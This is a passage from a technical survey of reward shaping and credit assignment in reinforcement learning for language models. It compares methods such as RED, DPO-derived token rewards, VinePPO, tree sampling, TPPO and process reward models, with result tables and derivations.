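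*RED* retested the attention method with both PPO and RLOO. The method produced lower reward-model scores than a terminal reward in all six comparisons, whereas Chan and colleagues had found higher scores in all three of theirs. GPT-4's judgments were more mixed. For LLaMA's summaries, they favoured attention weights over a terminal reward with PPO, but not with RLOO. Each group compared its own method with its own implementations of competing methods, which may explain part of the disagreement.

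### Log-ratios from a preference-trained model

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, get token rewards from a second language model. They first train a copy of the starting model with DPO, which fits the rankings directly without a separate reward model. A token's reward depends on how much this training changed its probability:

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

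where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), adds the score of a small reward model at the last token and then runs PPO with the usual KL penalty.

The formula has a theoretical justification. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected reward attainable from prefix $s$ after subtracting the KL penalty, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that attains it. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, one can show that

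$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

If DPO found $\pi^*$ exactly, the log-ratio would be the true reward for the token plus a change in potential. But RTO adds these log-ratios to another reward model's score, which changes the total reward and therefore the objective. Zhong and colleagues also tested a version that, at the last token, subtracts the sum of the answer's log-ratios. The extra rewards then add up to zero for every answer, so this version is shaping in the strict sense.

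They trained Llama-3-8B and measured how often a language model judged the trained model's answers better than a reference model's. The scores below are percentages, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Method | Source of the total reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, terminal reward | 8B reward model | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO, reward at every token | DPO model and 1B reward model | 27.00 | 20.3 |
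| RTO, reward at the end of each sentence | same | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO, reward at the last token | same | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| Strict shaping with log-ratios | 1B reward model | 27.52 | 19.2 |

The three RTO versions give every answer the same total reward and differ only in when the reward arrives. Moving all of it to the last token lowered the scores by 5.9 and 7.2 points. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that PPO, in practice, is sensitive to the timing of rewards. Strict shaping also did far better than PPO with a terminal reward, but that comparison is weaker evidence because the two runs used different reward models.

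Zhong and colleagues also found that RTO matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data. They support this with a theorem on searching for the best answer when the token rewards are a strong model's log-probabilities. A text's probability never rises as tokens are added, so a learner that knows a lower bound on the best answer's probability can discard every answer that begins with a prefix less likely than that bound. With a two-token vocabulary, 20-token answers, and a best answer whose probability is at least 1/8, a learner that sees only total rewards may have to try all 1,048,576 answers, while one that sees token rewards needs to try at most 16.

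The theorem explains little about the experiment, because PPO does not discard prefixes this way. In addition, the token rewards already contain the strong model's information about the answer, much like the hints towards a hidden direction in Chen and colleagues' construction.

### Learned rewards for segments

A token is often only a fragment of a word, and its contribution may depend on the tokens that follow. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, therefore reward short phrases. They start a new segment wherever the starting model is unsure about the next token, as measured by the entropy of its probabilities. They then train a reward model to score each segment. The data contain only rankings of whole answers, so the Bradley–Terry formula uses the average score of an answer's $T$ segments:

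$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i,a_i).$$

PPO, however, maximizes the sum of the segment scores, after standardizing them and dividing each one equally among the tokens of its segment. The reward model learned to match the average score to human rankings, and the optimal policy for the sum can differ from the optimal policy for the average. For example, an answer with five segments and an average standardized score of 0.8 has a higher average than an answer with ten segments and an average of 0.5, but a lower sum (4 against 5).

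The method still did well on AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction:

| Unit that receives a reward | Phi3-mini | Phi3.1-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 18.89 | 14.93 | 16.31 |
| Whole answer | 27.05 | 19.39 | 21.20 |
| Token | 27.82 | 22.48 | 23.84 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 26.19 | 25.11 |

Rewarding smaller units sometimes gave worse results. On Arena-Hard, Phi3-mini scored 27.2 with token rewards, 31.3 with whole-answer rewards and 34.0 with segment rewards. Training with sentence rewards gave a score of 25.56 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly lower than with whole-answer rewards, and produced the longest answers.

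To test whether the segment reward model simply judged responses more accurately, Yin and colleagues gave the average of its segment scores to the last token. Phi3-mini then scored 27.15, almost the same as with an ordinary reward model. The gain must therefore come from how PPO used the segment scores, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of rewarding earlier tokens from the effect of summing the scores instead of averaging them.

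In the reverse test, which scored segments with an ordinary reward model, Phi3-mini's score fell to 14.39, lower than before training, and the average length of its answers fell from 1,473 characters to 691. Rashid and colleagues' warning about prefix scores may explain part of this, but *RED* also used an ordinary reward model on unfinished text and did well. The difference is probably that *RED* uses changes in the score as rewards, so the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up, while this test apparently rewarded each segment with the score itself. If unfinished text tends to get negative scores, each additional segment lowers the total, and the model learns to stop early.

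Standardization also had a large effect. Yin and colleagues standardize each segment's score using a mean and spread predicted from the segment's relative position in the answer. With no standardization, or with one mean and spread for all positions, Phi3-mini scored between 17.34 and 20.30, well below the 27.05 of whole-answer PPO. Subtracting the same number from every segment changes an answer's total in proportion to its number of segments, so a poorly chosen number can easily reward or punish length. Standardization therefore changes the training objective, and it mattered more here than the choice between scoring segments and scoring whole answers.

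### When annotators mark the errors

All the methods above start from rankings of whole answers. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) instead had annotators mark errors in spans of text. They trained separate reward models for different kinds of error and used a weighted sum of the models' outputs as the reward in PPO.

These marks contain information that a single ranking lacks. Suppose an answer has nine true sentences and one false one, and annotators prefer another answer with ten true sentences. A mark on the false sentence identifies it immediately, whereas a reward model trained on rankings may need many similar pairs to learn which sentence was false. *RED*, attention weights and log-ratios can only redistribute what a model has learned from rankings.

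Rewarding marked spans deliberately changes the objective so that an answer with more errors gets a lower total. But if each false statement subtracts 0.5 and nothing rewards completeness, the model can get a perfect score by making no factual claims. The weights on the different reward models therefore determine how much the trained model says, as well as how accurate it is.

Span annotation takes a lot of human labour. If it works better than a single score, part of the benefit may come from the extra information annotators provide, so this wouldn't show that spreading an existing score over tokens also helps.

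### The case for one score per answer

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that token-level methods are unnecessary when the only real reward comes at the end of the text. In their most relevant experiment, they trained Llama-7B on dialogue using PPO with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with each increase in $\lambda$ and was highest at 1, where the critic is only a baseline. Relying on this critic's predictions to reduce noise did more harm than good.

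They then compared treating each token as an action with treating the whole answer as one action. The table gives the percentage of the trained model's answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer from the dataset.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Token actions, $\lambda = 1$, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
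| Whole-answer REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two completions per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four completions per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The second and third methods perform almost equally well, as expected, because both credit tokens with the final score minus a baseline and differ mainly in the baseline. RLOO does better than both. The result supports dropping the critic when there is only a terminal reward, but it does not show whether adding rewards for unfinished text would help. Ahmadian and colleagues list this as a limitation.

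Their results also suggest that PPO with a terminal reward is often a weak baseline. On dialogue, their PPO-trained Llama wrote answers averaging only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with four completions. If PPO performs badly because of errors in its critic, a trainer can either add token rewards or stop relying on the critic. A fair test of *RED* or log-ratio shaping would therefore compare it with PPO at $\lambda = 1$. The RLOO results in *RED* come closest to this test. For LLaMA's answers to questions, the gains there were much smaller than with PPO at $\lambda = 0.95$.

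Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the low noise to the model concentrating its probability on a few tokens. After the first token, their Llama model gave about 60% of the probability to the most likely next token and more than 90% to the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. But the uncertainty at each step still adds up over a whole answer, so the experiment with $\lambda$ is better evidence that noise was not the main obstacle.

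They also found that PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average and that removing it did no harm. Interactions between clipping and reward shaping are therefore unlikely to explain much in similar training runs.

Later comparisons do not settle whether simpler methods are better. In *RED*, PPO with a terminal reward scored higher than RLOO at answering questions with LLaMA (1.46 to −0.08) and slightly higher at summarizing Reddit posts (0.218 to 0.202). Ahmadian and colleagues had found RLOO with four completions ahead of PPO by 10 percentage points at summarizing the same kind of posts. The models and measures differ, but the reversal suggests that implementation and tuning can matter as much as where the reward is assigned.

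## Experiments with roll-out estimates in mathematical reasoning

In experiments on training from human preferences, PPO's critic often seemed to be its weak point, but those experiments could not show how well PPO would do with accurate values. Mathematics makes that test possible, because a program can check the final answer of any continuation. Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's critic with roll-out estimates of value and called the result VinePPO.

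### PPO without its critic

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion) on the competition problems of MATH and on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They first trained each model to imitate worked solutions from the dataset. During reinforcement learning, every method went through the problems eight times and sampled eight completions per problem each time. A completion could have up to 1,024 tokens and received a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct. They tuned PPO's settings, including $\lambda$, the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, and kept those settings for VinePPO, which samples nine continuations from each boundary between reasoning steps.

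VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO, RLOO and two simpler methods that learn from the model's own answers without reinforcement learning. Its lead was larger on MATH, where the 7-billion-parameter model reached 42.8% accuracy with PPO. VinePPO's training iterations took longer than PPO's, but it needed far fewer of them to match PPO's best accuracy. The table gives the figures for MATH.

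| Model | Seconds per iteration, PPO | Seconds per iteration, VinePPO | Reduction in iterations | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9-fold | 3.0-fold |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8-fold | 1.5-fold |

The numbers for the larger model are consistent, since 2.8 × 312/583 is 1.5. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives a 1.9-fold reduction in time instead of the published 3.0. Either VinePPO's early iterations were much faster than its average, or one of the published numbers is wrong.

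The accuracy comparison is per training completion and the speed comparison is per hour on the same hardware, but VinePPO uses far more tokens than PPO. Guo and colleagues put the average MATH solution at about eight steps, so generating nine continuations from each step boundary adds roughly 30 answer-lengths of text to every completion. With the 7-billion-parameter model, VinePPO therefore generated about 11 times as much text as PPO to reach the same accuracy. It still finished sooner because generation was fast, at up to 30,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs. A comparison at equal tokens would have to let PPO train on many more completions.

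With RhoMath on MATH, increasing the continuations per boundary from one to three and then to nine raised accuracy each time and shortened the total training time. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that good problems are scarce and that a model learns nothing more from a problem it has already fitted. Roll-outs may therefore be worth the extra computation when problems are scarcer than computing power.

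PPO and VinePPO differ both in the quality of their value estimates and in how they turn values into credit, so the VinePPO paper is not quite right to attribute the whole difference in results to the estimates. PPO did best at $\lambda = 1$, where a token's credit also reflects chance in all the text sampled after it. VinePPO credits a step only with the change in value across that step. An extra PPO run with roll-out values as the baseline would have separated the two effects.

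PPO used the critic only as a baseline, so the critic's errors could not turn the average update in the wrong direction. However, those errors ruled out smaller values of $\lambda$, which would have removed more of the noise.

### What the critic had learned

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the critic by comparing its predictions with reference values from 256 continuations per prefix. With DeepSeekMath on MATH, the critic often gave high values to prefixes that almost always failed and low values to prefixes that almost always succeeded. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the reference started low and rose to 65% during training. For estimates from nine roll-outs, the share was between 70% and 90% throughout.

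A second test sampled five next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, the critic's choice was barely better than a random guess, which would be right 20% of the time. Nine roll-outs per candidate usually identified the best step, so ties can't explain the critic's failure. Some candidates must still have been nearly tied, since most steps hardly change the chance of success, and this makes the test hard for any method.

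The critic did well by the usual measure, though. Its explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of its mean squared error to the variance of the true values, was between 0.7 and 0.9. Both findings can hold because most of the variance can come from differences between problems. Suppose half the problems have an average value of 0.7 and the other half 0.3, and each prefix is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below its problem's average. The variance between problems is 0.04 and the variance within them is 0.01. A critic that always predicts the problem's average has a mean squared error of 0.01, so it explains 80% of the total variance of 0.05. But it gives every candidate step in a problem the same value, so it can only guess which is best.

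A critic's training pushes it towards this kind of solution, because every prefix of a completion gets the same label, the final reward, and the critic is trained on each problem many times. The explanation also fits how the errors changed along a completion. The critic's error grew towards the end, while the roll-outs' error shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memorization early on, when completions resemble those from training, but has to generalize later, when they have diverged.

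Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, found the same weakness in a newer model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They sampled 128 continuations at each of nine positions in an answer and checked how often the critic correctly predicted whether the chance of success rose or fell between neighbouring positions. It was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one answer, the model wrote the false claim "The only solution is x=0", and the chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.04.

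Credit for individual steps can pick out a mistake. One problem gives $f(x) = 2x-3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5-4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The model should have looked for the $x$ at which $f(x) = 4$, but it started computing $f(4)$ instead. VinePPO gave that step −0.6 and every later step zero, because the model had already lost its chance of reaching the correct answer. In another solution, two routine steps in adding fractions got −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contained a mistake or an insight. One unlucky set of nine continuations sampled between the two steps could produce this pattern.

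### Fewer cuts

Guo and colleagues reduced the computation needed for roll-outs by cutting solutions at fewer points. Their method, SPO-chain, cuts after every fifth token to which the model gave a probability below 0.9, and samples nine continuations from each cut. They trained RhoMath on GSM8K, where solutions are short. SPO-chain reached 56.7% on the test set, 6 to 12 points above PPO and GRPO. It also beat VinePPO and took less time to generate text. They took VinePPO's score from the paper by Kazemnejad and colleagues. With DeepSeekMath on MATH, SPO-chain roughly matched VinePPO with far fewer cuts.

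Cutting the answer every two unlikely tokens instead of every five was only slightly better, while cutting every hundred was much worse. Cutting based on unlikely tokens also worked better than cutting at line breaks or into three equal parts, even though the three-part method used more continuations.

But much of the gain over GRPO did not need roll-outs at all. SPO-chain also applies a mask, which restricts the update to tokens with a probability below 0.9. Guo and colleagues tested each method with and without it, and these are the GSM8K accuracies:

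| Method | All tokens | Unlikely tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| SPO-chain | 55.0 | 56.7 |

Roll-outs added 9.3 points without the mask and 3.1 points with it. The mask requires no extra sampling and by itself closed most of the gap. Guo and colleagues think it may reduce overfitting. In their GRPO runs without the mask, accuracy on the training problems kept rising while validation accuracy stalled, and the model wrote fewer and fewer distinct answers. If so, part of what looks like better credit assignment may be protection against training too long on a small dataset. Credit from roll-outs would provide some of the same protection, since it is zero for most steps once the model can solve a problem reliably.

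### Training on the continuations

For longer answers, Guo and colleagues sample answers in a tree, a method called SPO-tree. The model writes six versions of the first 600 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 600, and finishes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 answers per problem. To keep one problem from dominating an update, the trainer spreads these answers over the next eight iterations.

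They compared this tree with GRPO at equal wall-clock time, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. During training, they limited the text to about 2,000 tokens at first and then to about 4,000. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH, under three length limits at test time.

| Limit at test time | Before RL | GRPO | SPO-tree |
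|---|---|---|---|
| 2K tokens | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4K tokens | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32K tokens | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

The lead of 11.6 points at the tightest token limit shrinks to 0.8 points, or four problems, when the limit is long enough for the model to finish. SPO-tree mainly taught the model to reach the answer sooner. Roll-outs are well suited to this because if a model spends 600 of its 2,000 tokens without making progress, more of the continuations hit the limit before finishing, and the estimated value drops at that point. GRPO penalizes the wasted tokens only when the whole answer fails.

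However, SPO-tree used the mask in this comparison and GRPO did not. The mask alone had raised GRPO's score by 7.9 points on GSM8K, so it is unclear how much of SPO-tree's lead came from the tree. On GSM8K, trees with four, six and eight branches at each level performed about equally well given the same amount of time, although the smallest tree was ahead early in training and the larger ones were ahead later.

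In *TreeRL*, Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025) place the branches where the model is most uncertain. They start with six complete answers to a problem, find the two most uncertain tokens in each and have the model write two new endings from each of those tokens. This gives 30 answers for about as many generated tokens as 16 separate ones. On 500 olympiad-level problems, the tree used 12% more tokens than the separate answers and contained at least one correct answer for 56.9% of the problems, compared with 52.4% for the separate answers. Branching at random tokens gave 54.8% and used even more tokens.

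For a step from $s$ to $s'$, the credit in TreeRL is

$$\frac{\left[V(s')-V(s_0)\right] + \left[V(s')-V(s)\right]}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where the values are the shares of correct answers below each point in the tree and $n$ is the number of answers that contain the step. The numerator is twice the usual roll-out credit, except that the baseline is the average of the value at the start of the answer and the value at the start of the step. The square root is the same compromise that Gerogiannis and colleagues use for shared stretches of text.

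Hou and colleagues averaged accuracy over five mathematics tests and one coding test, with training answers of up to 8,192 tokens:

| Model | Before RL | 16 separate answers | 30 answers in trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 24.7 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.0 | 41.6 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 63.6 | 64.5 | 65.8 |

This comparison is roughly per generated token, not per hour. The tree needs two rounds of generation, and its sampling took about twice as long. The tree runs also used more computation for the updates, with 480 answers per batch instead of 256.

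That difference in batch size matters a lot. When Hou and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-14B model on only 16 of the 30 answers, the average fell by 3.2 points, to just below the result with separate answers. Dropping the second bracket from the credit lowered the average by 1.3 points. Without that bracket, the method is close to outcome-only training, because by Sullivan and Koller's theorem, giving a shared stretch its average reward changes nothing by itself. Credit for individual steps thus seems to explain somewhat less than half of the 2.9-point lead, and the rest probably comes from getting nearly twice as many training answers out of the same amount of text.

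*TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree that requires more computation. The tree branches eight ways at up to three levels, with at most 384 tokens per segment, and the method compares each segment only with its siblings. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH and compared the method with GRPO, which used eight answers of up to 1,152 tokens. After 360 training steps, the model trained with the tree scored 2.9 points higher on average across four mathematics tests, and its answers were 18.1% shorter.

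This comparison is per update, and the tree samples more text in each update. A full tree has 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 segments, while eight separate answers have at most 24, so the tree can require up to 24 times as much text. The actual ratio was lower, since a branch stops when its answer is complete. Yang and colleagues do not report how much compute sampling took, but they acknowledge that their tree sampling is slow. GRPO could have trained on many more answers with that much extra text, which might have closed the 2.9-point gap.

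The tree runs also used a different normalization. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which exaggerates tiny differences. For example, rewards of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 give the same advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 1. Yang and colleagues divide by $\mu(1-\mu)$ instead, where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward. They say this keeps GRPO's scaling for right-or-wrong rewards, but $\mu(1-\mu)$ is the variance of such rewards, not their standard deviation. If one of eight siblings is correct, it gets an advantage of 8, compared with 2.6 under GRPO. Rare successes therefore count for much more, which could help or hurt results independently of the tree.

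Later work on trees has focused on the computation they require. *CATPO* (2026) points out that a TreeRPO tree whose answers are all correct or all wrong produces no gradient, so its text is wasted. *TRACE* (2026) keeps TreeRPO's update for mathematics and changes only where the tree branches. *TreePO* reuses the computation for shared prefixes and ends unpromising branches early.

### Better critics

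A critic that predicted values accurately would make this sampling unnecessary. Wang and colleagues think the usual critic fails because it predicts the value of each prefix from scratch. The value usually changes very little from one token to the next, so even small errors in two neighbouring predictions can hide the change.

Their method, TPPO, makes the critic predict the changes. It relies on Bayes' rule, with each new token as a piece of evidence about whether the answer will succeed. In terms of log-odds, the evidence simply adds up:

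$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} + \log\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}.$$

In the four-step solution, the third step raised the chance of success from 0.20 to 0.85. The odds went from 0.25 to 5.67, so the model is about 23 times as likely to write that step in answers that succeed as in answers that fail. TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. The trainer fits these probabilities to the final outcomes. The method needs no roll-outs and no labels for individual steps, and the rest of PPO stays the same.

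The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests after training with eight completions per prompt, each up to 8,192 tokens long. VAPO is a version of PPO adapted to long answers, and SPPO uses one predicted success rate per prompt as the baseline for every token.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 18.0 | 23.1 |
| PPO | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 35.4 | 38.5 |
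| VAPO | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| SPPO | 35.6 | 38.0 |
| TPPO | 41.6 | 45.9 |

All methods use the same number of completions per prompt and none samples extra continuations, so the comparison uses equal numbers of completions and, unless answer lengths differ a lot, roughly equal numbers of tokens. TPPO gained 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO, more than the trees gained over separate answers in the experiments by Hou and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. It did almost as well with one completion per prompt, where GRPO cannot work, reaching 44.9% with the larger model. Its gain over GRPO was much smaller on Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, where TPPO scored 19.9%, GRPO 19.0% and PPO 16.3%.

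It is less clear that TPPO works by recognizing good and bad steps. To compare critics fairly, Wang and colleagues froze the language model and trained different critics on its answers. TPPO's critic predicted the direction of a change in value correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the standard critic. When they counted only changes larger than the sampling error of the reference values, the figures were 53.9% and 51.2%, still close to guessing. By comparison, nine roll-outs at each end of the harmful second step in the four-step solution would detect the fall in value from 0.45 to 0.20 about four times in five.

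Wang and colleagues also report that, from the second checkpoint on, TPPO gave credit the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO. At $\lambda = 1$, the credit is positive for every correct answer and negative for every wrong one, as long as the critic's prediction lies between 0 and 1. TPPO guarantees this by converting the prediction to a probability, while a standard critic can predict 1.1 or −0.1. The improvement may therefore come largely from keeping predictions in range.

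Staying in range explains only part of the higher accuracy. A standard critic that also output probabilities and used the same loss function as TPPO did better than PPO but worse than TPPO. TPPO's values were also closer to the roll-out reference at every position tested, although both its error and PPO's grew towards the end of the answer. Since the main experiments used $\lambda = 1$, the better values could help only by reducing noise. TPPO still did better than PPO at $\lambda = 0.95$, and at $\lambda = 0$ with segments as the unit of credit, where the critic's predictions determine the credit directly.

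Wang and colleagues did not compare TPPO with any method that trains on roll-out estimates, so it remains open whether a critic like TPPO's can replace such estimates. Kazemnejad and colleagues used roll-out estimates to beat a standard critic on answers of up to 1,024 tokens, where a continuation takes little computation. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, each continuation can be eight times as long, while a critic still needs only one pass over the text.

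## Experiments with learned step rewards and teacher signals in reasoning

A trainer can avoid sampling roll-outs during reinforcement learning by sampling them once beforehand and training a network to predict their results. This network, called a process reward model, then scores every step of a new answer in one pass.

### From roll-outs to step labels

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues (2023) built a step reward model for GSM8K and MATH. They collected about 440,000 solutions written by models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. After each step, another model wrote eight continuations, and they labelled the step good if at least one reached the correct answer. They also considered a soft label, the share of correct continuations, which is the ordinary roll-out estimate.

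Hard labels can count a harmful step as good. In the four-step solution, the second step lowers the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.20, but eight continuations from there include at least one success 83% of the time, so the step usually counts as good. Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand to check the method. Hard labels from four continuations by a 70-billion-parameter model were right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell with more continuations, probably because lucky successes became more common. Even so, reward models trained on hard and soft labels were about equally good at picking the best of many answers.

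Labelling every step of a ten-step solution requires generating 80 continuations. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method, OmegaPRM, that looks for the first error by divide and conquer. Halving the search range each time takes about four tests for a 16-step solution, instead of sixteen.

Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, giving a reward at the end of each step. For comparison, they ran PPO with a learned outcome reward model, which scores only the finished answer.

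| Training | Llama 2, GSM8K | Llama 2, MATH | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Outcome reward model | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| Step rewards | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Step rewards added between 0.8 and 2.4 points. Part of this gain may come from a better grader, because the process reward model was also better than the outcome reward model at picking correct answers from the starting models. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) puts the gain from automatically labelled step rewards in earlier work at only 1 to 2%.

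There are good reasons to expect such a small benefit. The labels measure the chance of success of a model much like the one in training, and rewarding a model with its own exact advantage only rescales the update. At best, the rewards reduce noise, and the reward model's errors add some back. The scores also measure how promising the text is after each step, not how much the step improved it, so a mediocre step in a promising solution earns a high reward.

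Fixed reward models also become outdated. Before reinforcement learning, Mistral scored 37.3% on MATH500 when the process reward model chose among 256 answers, and 35.1% with a majority vote. After training, it scored 41.1% with the same reward model and 42.3% with a majority vote. Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues suggest that the reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved model.

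### Progress under a different model

Setlur and colleagues changed both what the step reward measures and whose success it measures. They reward a step with the change in the success rate of a second model, the prover $\mu$:

$$A^\mu(s,a) = V^\mu(s') - V^\mu(s),$$

where $s'$ is the text after step $a$. The training objective is the usual outcome reward plus $\alpha$ times these changes, and the credit for a step is

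$$c = Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,A^\mu(s,a),$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of the text after the step for the model in training, $\pi$.

The trainer credits each step only with the change it makes in the prover's success. If the trainer also added the changes from later steps, the prover would serve only as another baseline.

A useful prover has to be neither very weak nor very strong. A very weak prover fails whatever the model writes, and a very strong one succeeds from almost anywhere, so in both cases the change in its chance of success is close to zero at every step. For example, if the model only restates the question, a strong prover has the same chance of success before and after.

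Setlur and colleagues formalize this with an idealized update, which multiplies the probability of each step by $\exp\left(\eta\,(Q^\pi + A^\mu)\right)$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For a small learning rate $\eta$, their derivation bounds the improvement in the model's average value from below, up to a constant factor, by

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\left(A^\mu(s,a)\right) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left(A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\right)\right].$$

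The first term measures how strongly the prover distinguishes between the steps the model tends to write. The second measures agreement, and it is negative if the prover tends to favour steps that lower the model's own chances. (The last lines of the published proof print this term with a minus sign, which contradicts the explanation in the text.)

The proof also has a more serious sign error. It needs the prover's average advantage under the old policy minus that under the new one, but it uses the reverse. Correcting this gives, to first order in $\eta$, an improvement of

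$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\left(A^\pi(s,a)\right) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left(A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\right)\right].$$

The first term is now the gain from outcome rewards alone, so the prover affects only the second, which is the correlation between the prover's advantages and the model's, multiplied by the spread of each. The prover's advantages still have to distinguish steps and broadly agree with the model's, but distinguishing steps brings no immediate gain without that agreement.

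A prover may still help later in training. Suppose the model succeeds 10% of the time after either of two steps, while the prover succeeds 60% of the time after the first and 20% after the second. Moving the model towards the first step does not immediately raise its success rate. But if that step begins an approach the model can learn to finish, later updates can raise it. Setlur and colleagues also see exploration as the main benefit.

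They suggest a simple family of provers called best-of-$K$, which sample $K$ answers from the model and succeed if any of them is correct. If the model's chance of answering correctly after a step is $V$, the prover's chance of success is $1-(1-V)^K$. The table shows the difference between the prover's chances after two alternative steps.

| Model's chance after the two steps | $K = 1$ | $K = 4$ | $K = 32$ |
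|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These provers always rank two steps from the same prefix in the same order as the model does, but they widen the difference between steps on hard problems and narrow it on easy ones. A hard *Math-Shepherd* label equals, on average, the success rate of a best-of-8 prover, although that method uses the rate itself as the reward rather than the change in it.

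### The planted sequence

Setlur and colleagues tested provers of different strengths on an artificial task in which a small network writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15. The reward is 1 if the text contains a hidden sequence of five tokens, and 0 otherwise. The prover has access to this sequence. Whenever the text ends with the first part of the sequence, the prover gives the correct next token a weight of $g$, where $g$ is the prover's strength. If every other token has a weight of 1, it picks the correct token 42% of the time at $g = 10$ and 88% of the time at $g = 100$.

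The network began with supervised training on samples from a policy of strength 5. With a prover of strength 10, it reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations, while training with the outcome reward alone was ineffective. Only provers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped. Outside this range, the prover's advantages were close to zero in most states. After 100 iterations, the network trained with the prover benefited far more from repeated attempts, because it had learned to write parts of the sequence.

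The experiment shows why a middling prover is best, but it gives little evidence of how much provers help in practice. The prover's advantages reveal the next token in a secret sequence, much as the hints in Chen and colleagues' construction point towards a hidden direction. Estimating each value also took more than 100 roll-outs, which the iteration count doesn't include.

### Results with Gemma

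In the main experiments, Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, first on MATH solutions and then on the models' own correct answers. For the reinforcement learning that followed, they used REINFORCE with a learned baseline and limited answers to 512 tokens. A fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter network predicted the prover's success, so training itself required no roll-outs.

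Accuracy rose by 11 points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger one. Both finished more than 7 points above models trained with outcome rewards alone, and matched their accuracy in about a sixth of the iterations. The probability of solving a problem at least once in $N$ attempts was also over 7 points higher for every $N$ up to 128. After outcome-only training, this probability was lower than the original supervised model's from $N = 64$, which suggests that the answers had become less varied.

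The best weight $\alpha$ was 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger. In the four-step solution, a perfect baseline gives the harmful second step a credit of +0.55. If the prover has the same chances as the model, adding 3 × (−0.25) lowers this credit to −0.20. Weights this large can penalize a bad step in a correct answer and reinforce a good step in a wrong one.

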